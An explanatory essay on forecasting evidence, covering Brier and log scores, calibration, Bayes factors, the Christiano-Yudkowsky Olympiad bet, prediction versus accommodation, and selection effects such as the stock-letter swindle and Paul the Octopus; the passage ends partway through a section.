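# How much one correct prediction should raise trust in a forecaster

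## What does it mean to trust a forecaster, and how is a forecast scored?

A forecast is a claim about an outcome nobody knows yet, such as tomorrow's rain, next year's inflation or the winner of an election. Listeners can rarely check the reasoning behind it, so they rely on the forecaster's record, which is often a single famous correct prediction. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have all studied how much trust such a success justifies.

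In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like", and much of it came true. He was later the lead author of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which AI systems become superhuman within a few years and able to take control from humanity. Collier (2026) interviewed him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His earlier success made her nervous, because she found parts of *AI 2027* implausible and did not want them to happen. She asked how far that success should move her towards thinking him generally right, and he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

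### What "trust" can mean

Collier might have been asking whether to believe Kokotajlo's next forecast of the kind he had already made, in which case his record is direct evidence. Or she might have been asking whether to believe a different kind of forecast. His record helps there only if both kinds require the same ability. For example, predicting rain well is little evidence that someone can predict elections.

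It isn't obvious which of these describes *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo pointed out that it looks fewer years ahead than the 2021 essay did, which should make it easier to get right. But it also has to get more technological transitions right, including an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up the development of better AI), which should make it harder. The new forecast is therefore well within the range of the old one in years but goes well beyond it in transitions.

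Trusting a forecaster can also mean trusting them more than the alternatives. A listener who has to make a decision this week needs the best forecaster available, even if none is very good, and can sensibly prefer Kokotajlo to a rival while doubting most of what he predicts. The alternative can also be the listener's own judgment. In *Deference done better* (2021), the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues define deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own.

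A record can justify relying on a forecaster over the alternative without justifying belief in the numbers she states. Suppose she says 70% for events that happen nine times in ten, and 30% for events that happen one time in ten. A listener with no information, who would otherwise say 50% every time, should not repeat her 70%, since the true figure is 90%. But if the listener is offered bets worth taking only when the event is more than 60% likely, going by 50% means refusing them all, while going by her figures means taking the good ones and refusing the bad ones. Whatever odds a bet offers, the listener does at least as well on average by using her figures.

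### Questions, base rates and skill

A probability forecast assigns an event a number from 0% to 100%. Checking it requires a question with a deadline, a rule for deciding the answer, and the outcome. A question whose outcome is known is a *resolved question*, and only resolved questions can enter a forecaster's record. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a large research programme called the Good Judgment Project, explains how it resolves questions in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Its staff normally count only events that occur after a question's launch and before its deadline, to the second in Pacific Time. They use official figures as first released, even if these are later revised, and may void a question if its outcome stays in serious dispute.

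The *base rate* is how often events of a given kind happen, or how often a guesser without special knowledge would be right. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) considered ten forecasts of rain, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. He showed that a forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time. A forecaster has to score better than that to show skill. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a person who always predicts a dry day is right 99 times out of 100 without knowing anything about weather.

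Beating the base rate once, or on one batch of questions, is *performance*, the accuracy someone showed on those questions with luck mixed in. *Skill* is the lasting ability that makes a forecaster more accurate than others on average. Psychologists who study forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on the same questions, explain the difference with a game of one-on-one basketball. The final score measures how the two players performed that day, and a single correct prediction is like one basket. If the players met again, the score would almost certainly be different, and a new opponent would change it further. Skill is whatever carries over from game to game, and it can't be observed directly.

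In psychology, test theory expresses the same idea as an equation: observed score = true skill + error. The error averages out over many questions, but only if forecasters face equally hard questions or someone corrects for differences in difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) therefore defines forecasting skill as a tendency to do consistently well relative to others across many questions.

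### Calibration, and telling likely from unlikely

A forecaster has good *calibration* when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff attach probabilities to what a grant will achieve. Of the predictions given probabilities between 60% and 70%, 86 out of 130 came true, or 66%. Between 20% and 30%, 20 out of 73 came true, or 27%. Only 5 of the 8 predictions above 90% came true, which suggests overconfidence, but eight cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

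Calibration can take little skill. Prieto imagines a stock market in which individual shares rise and fall while the total stays level. Someone who says "50%" about every share, every month, will be perfectly calibrated but never make money. To profit, an investor must tell the shares that will rise from those that will fall. The usual name for this ability is *discrimination*. Prieto calls it "resolution", which here has nothing to do with resolving questions.

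### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score* takes in both abilities at once. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the gap, and average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a perfectly mistaken one scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some papers use a scale that runs from 0 to 2, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so on a yes/no question it counts the same gap twice. Good Judgment Open and Atanasov and Himmelstein keep that version. Prieto had to halve a published score of 0.42, for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, before setting it beside Open Philanthropy's 0.217. (Even then the two groups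 had answered very different questions.)

*Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score someone would get by stating the base rate every time. For yes/no questions with base rate b, that is b × (1 − b). Open Philanthropy's base rate was close to 50%, so its uncertainty term was 0.25. Prieto puts discrimination at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. With a total score of 0.217, this leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. The staff had a fair idea of how much they knew but were not much good at picking out which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to make.

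The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another public forecasting site, uses the natural logarithm. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who gave the right answer 100% gets 0, the best possible score, and one who gave it 0% gets minus infinity.

Here is one 70% forecast under both rules, with a 50% forecast for comparison.

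| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score (0 to 1) | Brier score (0 to 2) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | event happens | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| 70% | event does not happen | 0.49 | 0.98 | −1.20 |
| 50% | either | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Some sensible-looking rules are not. In an example from Metaculus, the score is the probability placed on the correct answer, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% earns 0.80.

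The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21. One who says 90% to look bold expects 0.25, the same as one who says 50%.

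The log score penalizes the bold forecaster more heavily. Its average for the same event is −0.61 for a forecast of 70%, −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%. The penalty becomes severe near certainty. According to Metaculus, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

### One outcome cannot make a 70% forecast right or wrong

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If the event in the table fails to happen, the forecaster is not wrong, because a 70% forecast allows for this three times in ten. If the event does happen, she is not proved right either, since someone who had said 51% or 99% could claim the same success.

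A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, where lower is better. A single score can easily favor the worse forecaster. If the true chance is 70%, a rival who says 99% will beat her seven times in ten, scoring 0.0001 to her 0.09. The rival's expected score is much worse, about 0.29 against 0.21, but the difference shows only over a series of questions.

A short run of forecasts may not be enough to judge whether a forecaster is well calibrated. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. The standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with good calibration.

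### Why nobody can score "this may happen"

A forecast of 70% at least states its probability, which a forecast in words can leave unclear. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent (1964), who had helped to produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. He then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

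No attack came, so a board member who meant 20% would get a Brier score of 0.04 and one who meant 80% would get 0.64, even though both had endorsed the same sentence.

Wark (1964), in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers and found wide agreement on what "probably" means but none on "possibly" or "might". "May" barely met the standard for agreement, with 73% of the analysts within ten points of 50%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools older studies and puts "may" at 49.5%. Scoring "may" as 50% is still a problem, partly because the speaker would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened. A listener could challenge a written 50% on a rare event by comparing it with the low base rate, but a speaker who says "may" isn't committed to 50%. Kent listed "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms for "possible". He wanted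 analysts to reserve "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they can't estimate, which makes the word compatible with any outcome.

Listeners add to the problem by assigning their own probabilities to vague words. According to research summarised in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and they interpret the same expression as more likely when the consequences are more severe.

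Forecasters have a motive to be vague. In Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the example of the 2016 US election, when a pundit who put a percentage on Hillary Clinton's victory risked embarrassment, while one who spoke of a "distinct possibility" was safe either way. But vagueness makes even honest forecasters less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded off 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories and found that accuracy consistently suffered.

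A prediction needs a deadline as much as it needs a number. Prieto observes that if a prediction has no deadline, nobody can ever mark it false, because the event might still happen; 57 of Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions had no deadline. Forecasts written as stories tend to lack numbers. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought he had overestimated how fast new chip factories would appear, but that his predictions had not been quantitative enough to judge how wrong or right they were.

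## How much does one correct call prove, by the rules of probability?

One outcome is evidence about a forecaster, even though it cannot prove a 70% forecast right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence, gives how much the outcome should change our trust in the forecaster.

Suppose one forecaster in ten is skilled at a certain kind of question. A listener hears that someone has just made a correct call on such a question, and knows nothing else about her. Before the call, the odds that she was skilled were 1 to 9. The rule is to multiply those odds by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the correct call is from a skilled forecaster than from an unskilled one:

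odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the call if skilled ÷ chance of the call if unskilled)

If skilled forecasters get such questions right 80% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, the Bayes factor for one correct call is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. If the odds that a forecaster is skilled start at 1:9, a correct call raises them to 1.6:9, which increases the probability from 10% to 15%.

Counting forecasters gives the same answer. Out of 1,000, 100 are skilled and 900 are not. Eighty of the skilled and 450 of the unskilled make the correct call. The listener knows only that this forecaster is one of those 530, so the chance that the forecaster is skilled is 80 out of 530, or about 15%. Skilled forecasters were more likely to be right, but unskilled forecasters still make up most of the 530 because there were nine times as many of them.

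Correctly predicting a rare event is stronger evidence of skill. Suppose 20% of skilled forecasters and 5% of unskilled ones predicted it. The Bayes factor is 4, which raises the chance that a forecaster who predicted it is skilled from 10% to 31%, so that forecaster is still more likely to be unskilled and lucky. Most skilled forecasters missed the event too, but the Bayes factor depends only on the ratio between the two groups' rates.

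Correctly predicting an event that everyone expected provides almost no evidence of skill. If 98% of skilled forecasters and 95% of unskilled ones predicted that an incumbent would win a safe seat, a correct call multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by only 1.03, which raises a 10% probability of skill to 10.3%.

| Kind of event | Skilled who call it | Unskilled who call it | Bayes factor of a hit | Chance of skill after a hit | Chance of skill after a miss |
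|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 4.3% |
| Rare | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% | 8.6% |
| Expected by everyone | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 10.3% | 4.3% |

The last column shows how trust changes when the event occurs but the forecaster did not call it. Missing a rare event lowers trust only a little, since nearly everybody missed it, but missing an obvious one lowers trust far more than calling it would have raised it.

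The starting figure of 10% is the listener's assumption, and it matters as much as the call does. After a correct call of the rare event, a listener who started at 1% should end at 4%, and one who started at 50% should end at 80%. So two people can agree about how impressive a prediction was and still disagree about whether to trust the forecaster.

An ordinary hit should raise the listener's confidence in the next forecast even less than it raises her belief in the forecaster's skill. Before the hit, she should have expected this person to be right 53% of the time (a tenth of 80% plus nine tenths of 50%). Afterward, she should expect 54.5%.

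Bayes factors multiply, so it is convenient to convert them to *bits of evidence*, which add. A factor of 2 is one bit, a factor of 4 is two bits, and so on. The rare call is worth 2 bits and the ordinary one about 0.7. Getting from 10% to 50% takes a factor of 9, or 3.2 bits, which is about what five ordinary hits in a row supply. Bits add this way only when the calls are independent. Predicting that a company will miss its sales target and that its share price will fall is closer to making one call than two.

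### Hit rates as a running average

Hit rates differ by degree, so a listener can estimate the hit rate itself instead of crudely sorting people into skilled and unskilled. The listener starts from a spread of possible values, usually a *Beta distribution*. Its two settings, *a* and *b*, work as though the listener had already seen the forecaster get about *a* questions right and *b* wrong. Its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

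The beta distribution gives a hit rate h a weight proportional to h^(a−1) × (1−h)^(b−1). Someone whose hit rate is h has a chance h of getting the next question right, so after a hit Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by h, which adds one to a. A miss multiplies the weight by 1−h, which adds one to b.

With a Beta(5,5) prior, a listener's estimate of the forecaster's hit rate starts at 5/10, or 0.50, and one hit raises it to 6/11, or 0.545. With a Beta(50,50) prior, the estimate also starts at 0.50, but one hit raises it only to 51/101, or 0.505. A listener with this second prior would need to see ten hits in a row to reach 0.545.

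The better prior depends on how much forecasters differ. Beta(5,5) suits a field where hit rates typically lie within about 15 percentage points of 50%, and Beta(50,50) suits one where they typically lie within about 5 points. If forecasters are nearly alike, a hit is nearly all luck, so we learn little from it.

The running average has its own weakness because it treats every hit the same. Predicting an upset and predicting a foregone conclusion both add one to a. It is reasonable for a batch of similar questions, but the Bayes factor is better for a single famous call.

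### The Olympiad bet

When two forecasters have stated probabilities, the listener doesn't have to guess how often skilled and unskilled people would make the call. The Bayes factor between the two forecasts is the probability that one gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. In a bet between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, Christiano worked out in advance how much each result should count.

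In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would develop, and they looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best high-school students. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They would bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

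In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. That was just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had written that if Yudkowsky won, he would get 1 bit of "epistemic credit". Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance to an AI winning gold and Christiano had given 8%, a ratio of 2, which is one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of 1.095.

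Both men had reason to accept the bet, even though Christiano risked one bit to win about an eighth of one. Christiano thought he would win 92% of the time, so he expected to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky, by his own probabilities, expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. These payoffs are differences between the two men's log scores. The one-bit payoff is a difference of 0.69 in natural logarithms, divided by 0.69 to convert it to bits.

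Yudkowsky won this bet on an event he had given a 16% chance. He earns credit only relative to Christiano, who gave it a lower chance. One commenter on the post gave 30%, which would earn about 0.9 bits against Yudkowsky on the same result. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano thought opinion was more divided, but admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the contrarian view.

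#### Twice the weight, or 1.05 times?

Christiano's original wording went beyond the 1 bit. He wrote that if he and Yudkowsky had been getting equal weight, then Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, and Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's without one. These weights follow for a listener who averages the two men's forecasts and reweights them by Bayes' rule. Another commenter checked this with play money. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano stakes 333 at odds of nine to one. A gold medal leaves Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one.

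One reader objected that observers should update by a factor closer to 1.05 if Yudkowsky won, and 1.005 if he lost. The reader thought that neither forecaster seemed to have put much effort into the question, and that a plain yes or no left out a lot of detail. For example, this reader would have updated more on a gold medal in 2022 than on one in 2025.

Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the factor of 2 is right for experts in a weighted average of that kind, but gave several reasons to move less. People already have other evidence about him and Yudkowsky, and that evidence isn't independent of the bet. They want to compare his model of AI with Yudkowsky's, but the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking. Neither had especially careful views on the question. Christiano moved the sentence about weights to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much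 either way.

Both numbers can be right, because they compare different pairs of hypotheses. The factor of 2 compares "the chance of a gold medal was 16%" with "the chance was 8%". A listener who wants to know whose general picture of AI is better needs to compare the chance of a gold medal if Yudkowsky's picture is correct with the chance if Christiano's is. These could be close. If she thinks they were 12.3% and 11.7%, the factor is 1.05. She can't get these chances from the two men's stated numbers alone, because someone with an accurate picture of AI can still make a poor guess about a mathematics contest.

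Christiano had said much the same before the result. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, so the bet mostly tested one intuition about an unfamiliar field. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be only weak evidence against his belief that progress is usually smooth in crowded areas. He thought many other questions would have tested their deeper disagreement better, but the two of them hadn't managed to find one where they gave clearly different answers.

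He did plan to change his mind about AI itself, writing that a gold medal might move him from 30% to 50% on a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI. That is a Bayes factor of 2.3 on a question close to the centre of the dispute, which seems a little inconsistent with his view that the bet tested so little. But the medal would have been evidence about takeoff even if Yudkowsky had never made a forecast. An event can move a listener some way towards a forecaster's conclusion while hardly raising the listener's trust in the forecaster on other subjects.

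The result also involved luck. Christiano expected the problems' difficulty for machines to vary a lot, so four contests gave an AI four chances at an easy one. The 2025 contest had one hard problem instead of the usual two. Epoch AI judged the five problems that the models solved to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Neither model solved the sixth, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had set beforehand. He had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

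### A call without a number has no definite Bayes factor

Yudkowsky's original forecast was "at least 16%", and Christiano couldn't calculate the credit from that. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of 2 if an AI won gold. If so, he wrote, Yudkowsky should name a higher probability in advance, so that Christiano would gain correspondingly more if no AI did. He emailed Yudkowsky and from then on treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

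An open-ended forecast lets the forecaster choose the number after the event. Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" is compatible with 90%. After a gold medal, a supporter could claim that he had meant 90%, which would gain him 3.5 bits. Had there been no medal, the same supporter could have claimed that he meant 16%, which would have lost him an eighth of a bit instead of the 3.2 bits he would have lost with a 90% forecast.

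Verbal forecasts have the same problem. Sherman Kent's colleagues took "a serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. If someone had used that phrase about the Olympiad, the credit against Christiano's 8% would be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 bits.

A flat statement that something will happen is only a little better, because it commits the speaker to one side but leaves the listener to estimate both halves of the Bayes factor. The worked example of a rare event assumed that 20% of skilled forecasters and 5% of unskilled ones would make the call. If 10% of unskilled forecasters would have made it, the chance that the forecaster is skilled after a hit is 18% instead of 31%. If only 2% would have, it is 53%. Usually nobody has measured the share of unskilled forecasters who would have made the call. For Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about AI, a reader has to guess how many other people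 writing at the time would have got the same things right if they had tried.

### Predicting an event and explaining it afterwards

A forecaster's reputation often rests on both events she predicted and events she explained afterward. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, describes someone with an inheritance choosing between two financial advisers. Both have detailed accounts of why certain investments rose and fell over the last five years, and both accounts fit the facts. One adviser gave her account before the five years began, and the other at the end. Most people would probably hire the one who gave her account beforehand.

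The Bayes factor explains this preference. Someone without skill would almost never predict five years of price changes correctly, so doing it is strong evidence of skill. But nearly anyone can make up a story that fits past prices, so a good fit is about equally probable whether or not the adviser knows anything, and the factor is close to 1.

The standard example comes from the philosopher of science Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. In one version, a subject writes down the results as a coin that seems normal is tossed 99 times, producing an apparently random sequence. The subject then predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In the other version, a subject predicts all 100 outcomes before the first toss. The first 99 predictions turn out to be correct, and the last is heads.

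Both subjects now assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. People Maher asked put the chance of heads on the 100th toss at about 50% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. They reasoned that the first subject is probably guessing, while the second must have some reliable way of predicting the coin.

Maher turned this into a proof by assuming, for simplicity, that a prediction method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)^99, and a reliable predictor gets them right with probability 1. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these probabilities, 2^99, or about 6 followed by 29 zeros. Even a listener who started out thinking that one person in a trillion could predict coin tosses should end up practically certain that this person can. A subject who reads back known results will match them with probability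 1, with or without a reliable method, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the match is no evidence of a reliable method.

Each correctly called coin toss gives exactly one bit of evidence, as much as Yudkowsky's win against Christiano did. The listener who started at one in a trillion would be at two in a trillion after one correct call, and would need about 40 in a row to reach even odds.

A single correct prediction can provide far more than one bit of evidence if a guesser would almost never have made it. Maher's example is Dmitri Mendeleyev, who arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight in his 1871 table, found gaps in the pattern, and described three undiscovered elements that should fill them. Other scientists were sceptical. Then a chemist found gallium, which matched one of the descriptions, and confidence in the other two rose markedly. After scandium matched the second, the Royal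 Society gave Mendeleyev a medal, before chemists found the third, germanium, in 1886. Maher points out that one or two more elements added very little data to the 62 already known, and concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleyev had predicted the new ones.

Historians and philosophers still argue about that case. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, find it unclear how much chemists were persuaded by the new elements and how much by the way the table neatly organised what they already knew. Some of Mendeleyev's other predictions were wrong.

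#### When does the order matter?

Maher lists the conditions his result depends on. The listener must be unsure whether the method is reliable, since otherwise a success can't change her mind. The decision to ask for a prediction must also carry no information about the answer. Suppose an experimenter has tossed the coin 100 times in secret. He shows the subject the first 99 results if the last toss was heads, and asks the subject to predict all 100 tosses if it was tails. Then a subject who is asked to predict and says heads for the last toss must be wrong about it, even if the first 99 predictions were correct.

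Other philosophers have denied that it matters in itself whether a hypothesis came before the evidence. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent reason behind it, and that this reason gives it weight. If the hypothesis was just a guess, he thought, coming first adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a related point by Marc Lange, who changed the coin example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then makes little or no difference whether the subject predicted the tosses or only saw them, because anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue.

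Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Real data contain random error as well as a pattern. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point, but it then fits the errors too and predicts new data badly. Someone who measures her desk at 150 centimetres can reasonably conclude that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, even though she has fitted that belief to the data.

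Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and accurately predicted the rest, while Annie saw all of it before proposing hers. Whether Penny's theory deserves more confidence depends on what else the listener knows. Her success makes no difference if the two theories are the same, or if the listener can compare them directly with a formula that penalises complexity. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A model with two parameters and a log probability of −20 scores −22, so it beats a model with ten parameters and a log probability of −15, which scores −25.

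But if the listener doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and it does favour her theory. Listeners are normally in this position with a forecaster. A commentator's explanation of a financial crash or a lost election has no parameters to count, and the commentator may have tried and dropped several others first. Douglas and Magnus, writing about scientific theories, know of no formula that can detect overfitting in an explanation, and they regard successful prediction as a crucial guard against it.

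Much of the philosophers' disagreement therefore stops mattering when we judge a person. Keynes can say that the forecaster's reasons deserved weight all along, and Maher can say that listeners learn from her success that those reasons were good. If she publishes her reasoning, listeners can examine it directly and rely less on her record. When the reasoning is hidden or too hard to judge, what she predicted beforehand is the better evidence.

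Even a long run of correct predictions is weaker evidence if many people were trying. Douglas and Magnus describe how Barnes extended the coin example to a community of people predicting tosses. If the community is large enough, the one who succeeds looks like a lottery winner.

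## Which hits do we hear of, and how many were lucky?

A swindler who knows nothing about shares can still send someone ten correct predictions in a row. In the scheme described in *Stock Scams and Pascal’s Triangle*, he starts with a mailing list of 1,024 people. He tells half of them that a certain share will go up and the other half that it will go down. If it goes down, he drops the 512 people he told it would go up, picks another share, and splits the remaining 512 in the same way. After ten rounds, one person is left, and every prediction she received was correct.

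John Allen Paulos told the story with a longer list in *Innumeracy*, as van Maanen recounts in *Letters from a clairvoyant*. A swindler who starts with 32,000 letters has 500 readers left after six rounds, who have each seen six correct predictions and might pay for a seventh.

The last of the 1,024 readers has seen ten correct calls in a row, which someone guessing would manage once in 1,024 tries. She therefore seems to have a Bayes factor of 1,024, or ten bits, in favour of skill. Learning how the trick works doesn't change that figure. The swindler could have crossed her out in any round, so his letters to her also had only one chance in 1,024 of being right all ten times. But she should start out suspecting a swindler, because swindlers write far more of these letters than people who can call ten share prices in a row. If she thinks they write a million times as many, then after ten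 correct letters the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that she is dealing with a swindler.

A journalist looking for amazing forecasters, by contrast, will always find a reader with ten correct letters, because one of the 1,024 will have them whatever the shares do. That reader's story is therefore not evidence that anyone can predict share prices.

Paul the Octopus became famous during the 2010 football World Cup. Before a match, his keepers at an aquarium in Oberhausen, Germany, lowered two boxes of food into his tank, each with a team's flag on it, and took the one he chose as his prediction. He was right about all eight matches, which would happen once in 256 tries by random guessing. At the European Championship two years earlier, he got four out of six. Random guessing would match or beat his total of 12 out of 14 about once in 155 tries. This record need not mean that he understood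 football, because other animals may have been picking winners too. If 100 of them had guessed the same eight matches at random, the chance that at least one would get them all right is about a third.

### Attempts that the listener never sees

In the earlier example, 20% of skilled forecasters and 5% of unskilled ones would correctly call a rare event, so a hit raised the chance that a forecaster was skilled from 10% to 31%. That calculation assumes the listener would have heard about the forecast whether or not it came true. Forecasters often break this assumption by making many bold calls and mentioning only the one that worked.

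Suppose a forecaster makes 20 bold calls, each with a 20% chance of coming true if she is skilled and a 5% chance if she is not. Her chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%, if she is skilled and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if she is not. The Bayes factor for at least one hit is therefore about 1.5, compared with 4 for a hit on a single call. It raises a 10% chance of skill only to 15%.

| Bold calls she made | Bayes factor when she shows only a hit | Chance of skill | Chance of skill if she shows every call and just one was a hit |
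|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 25% | 18% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 11% | 0.01% |

The last column shows why a forecaster might prefer to keep the list private. In 20 calls, a guesser expects one hit and a skilled forecaster expects four. A listener who sees only one hit in a list of 20 should therefore trust her much less than before she showed it. One hit in about nine calls leaves the chance of skill at roughly the 10% it started from.

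Listeners rarely know how many calls a forecaster made. A listener who thinks one call and 20 calls are equally likely should put the chance that the forecaster is skilled at 16%, almost as low as if she were sure it was 20. That is because most unskilled forecasters with a hit made 20 calls.

Financial forecasters rarely publish complete lists of their past forecasts. In an article for Advisor Perspectives, the investment writer Larry Swedroe quotes the columnist Jason Zweig, who joked that pigs will fly before an analyst releases one. Swedroe was able to grade the market commentator John Mauldin on a full list because Mauldin had published five forecasts for the five years to the end of 2019, with a probability for each. Most of the probabilities were around 90%, and Swedroe marked all five forecasts wrong. The five misses are weaker evidence against Mauldin than five independent misses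 would be, because he expected the dollar to rise as a result of the other events on his list.

### Many people guessing at once

One person making 20 predictions can look like 20 people making one each, because both will probably produce at least one hit, but the two cases need different corrections.

Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold call, and 100 of them are skilled. About 20 of the skilled people and 45 of the unskilled ones will be right. If a listener hears about one of these 65 people, the chance that the person is skilled is 20 out of 65, or 31%, the same as for a forecaster considered alone. With 10,000 people there would be 650 hits, 200 of them by skilled forecasters, and the chance would still be 31%. So the size of the crowd doesn't change the Bayes factor for a person who made one call.

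A larger crowd can still lower trust in each forecaster if it has a smaller share of skilled people. If a subject becomes fashionable and 9,000 people without skill join the original 1,000, only 1% of the forecasters are skilled. Then 20 skilled and 495 unskilled people make the correct call, so each of them has about a 4% chance of being skilled. The Bayes factor is still 4, but the listener should start from a prior of 1%.

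The number of forecasters matters far more if the listener wants to know whether anyone can foresee such events at all. She might compare a world where a tenth of forecasters are skilled with one where none are. With 1,000 forecasters, at least one hit is practically certain in either world, so hearing that somebody predicted the event is no evidence that any of them are skilled. Even with ten forecasters, the chance of at least one hit is 49% in the first world and 40% in the second, a Bayes factor of only 1.2.

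Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities illustrate this. Some people have said it will happen soon, others that it will never happen, and many have named dates in between. Even if all of them were guessing, someone would turn out to be about right.

Knowing the number of hits is more informative than knowing that someone had one. Among 1,000 people, we should expect about 65 hits in the world with skilled forecasters and about 50, give or take 7, in the world without them. The listener can also ask the people who were right to try again. Of the 65, about four skilled and two unskilled forecasters would be right a second time, so each person with two hits would have a 64% chance of being skilled. But two or three people would also be right twice in the world without skill, so hearing that somebody was right twice is no better evidence that skill exists than hearing that somebody was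 right once.

#### Does it help to demand good arguments?

A listener might ignore forecasters whose predictions came true but who hadn't given good reasons in advance. Few lucky guessers will have given any, which suggests that the forecasters who remain are mostly skilled.

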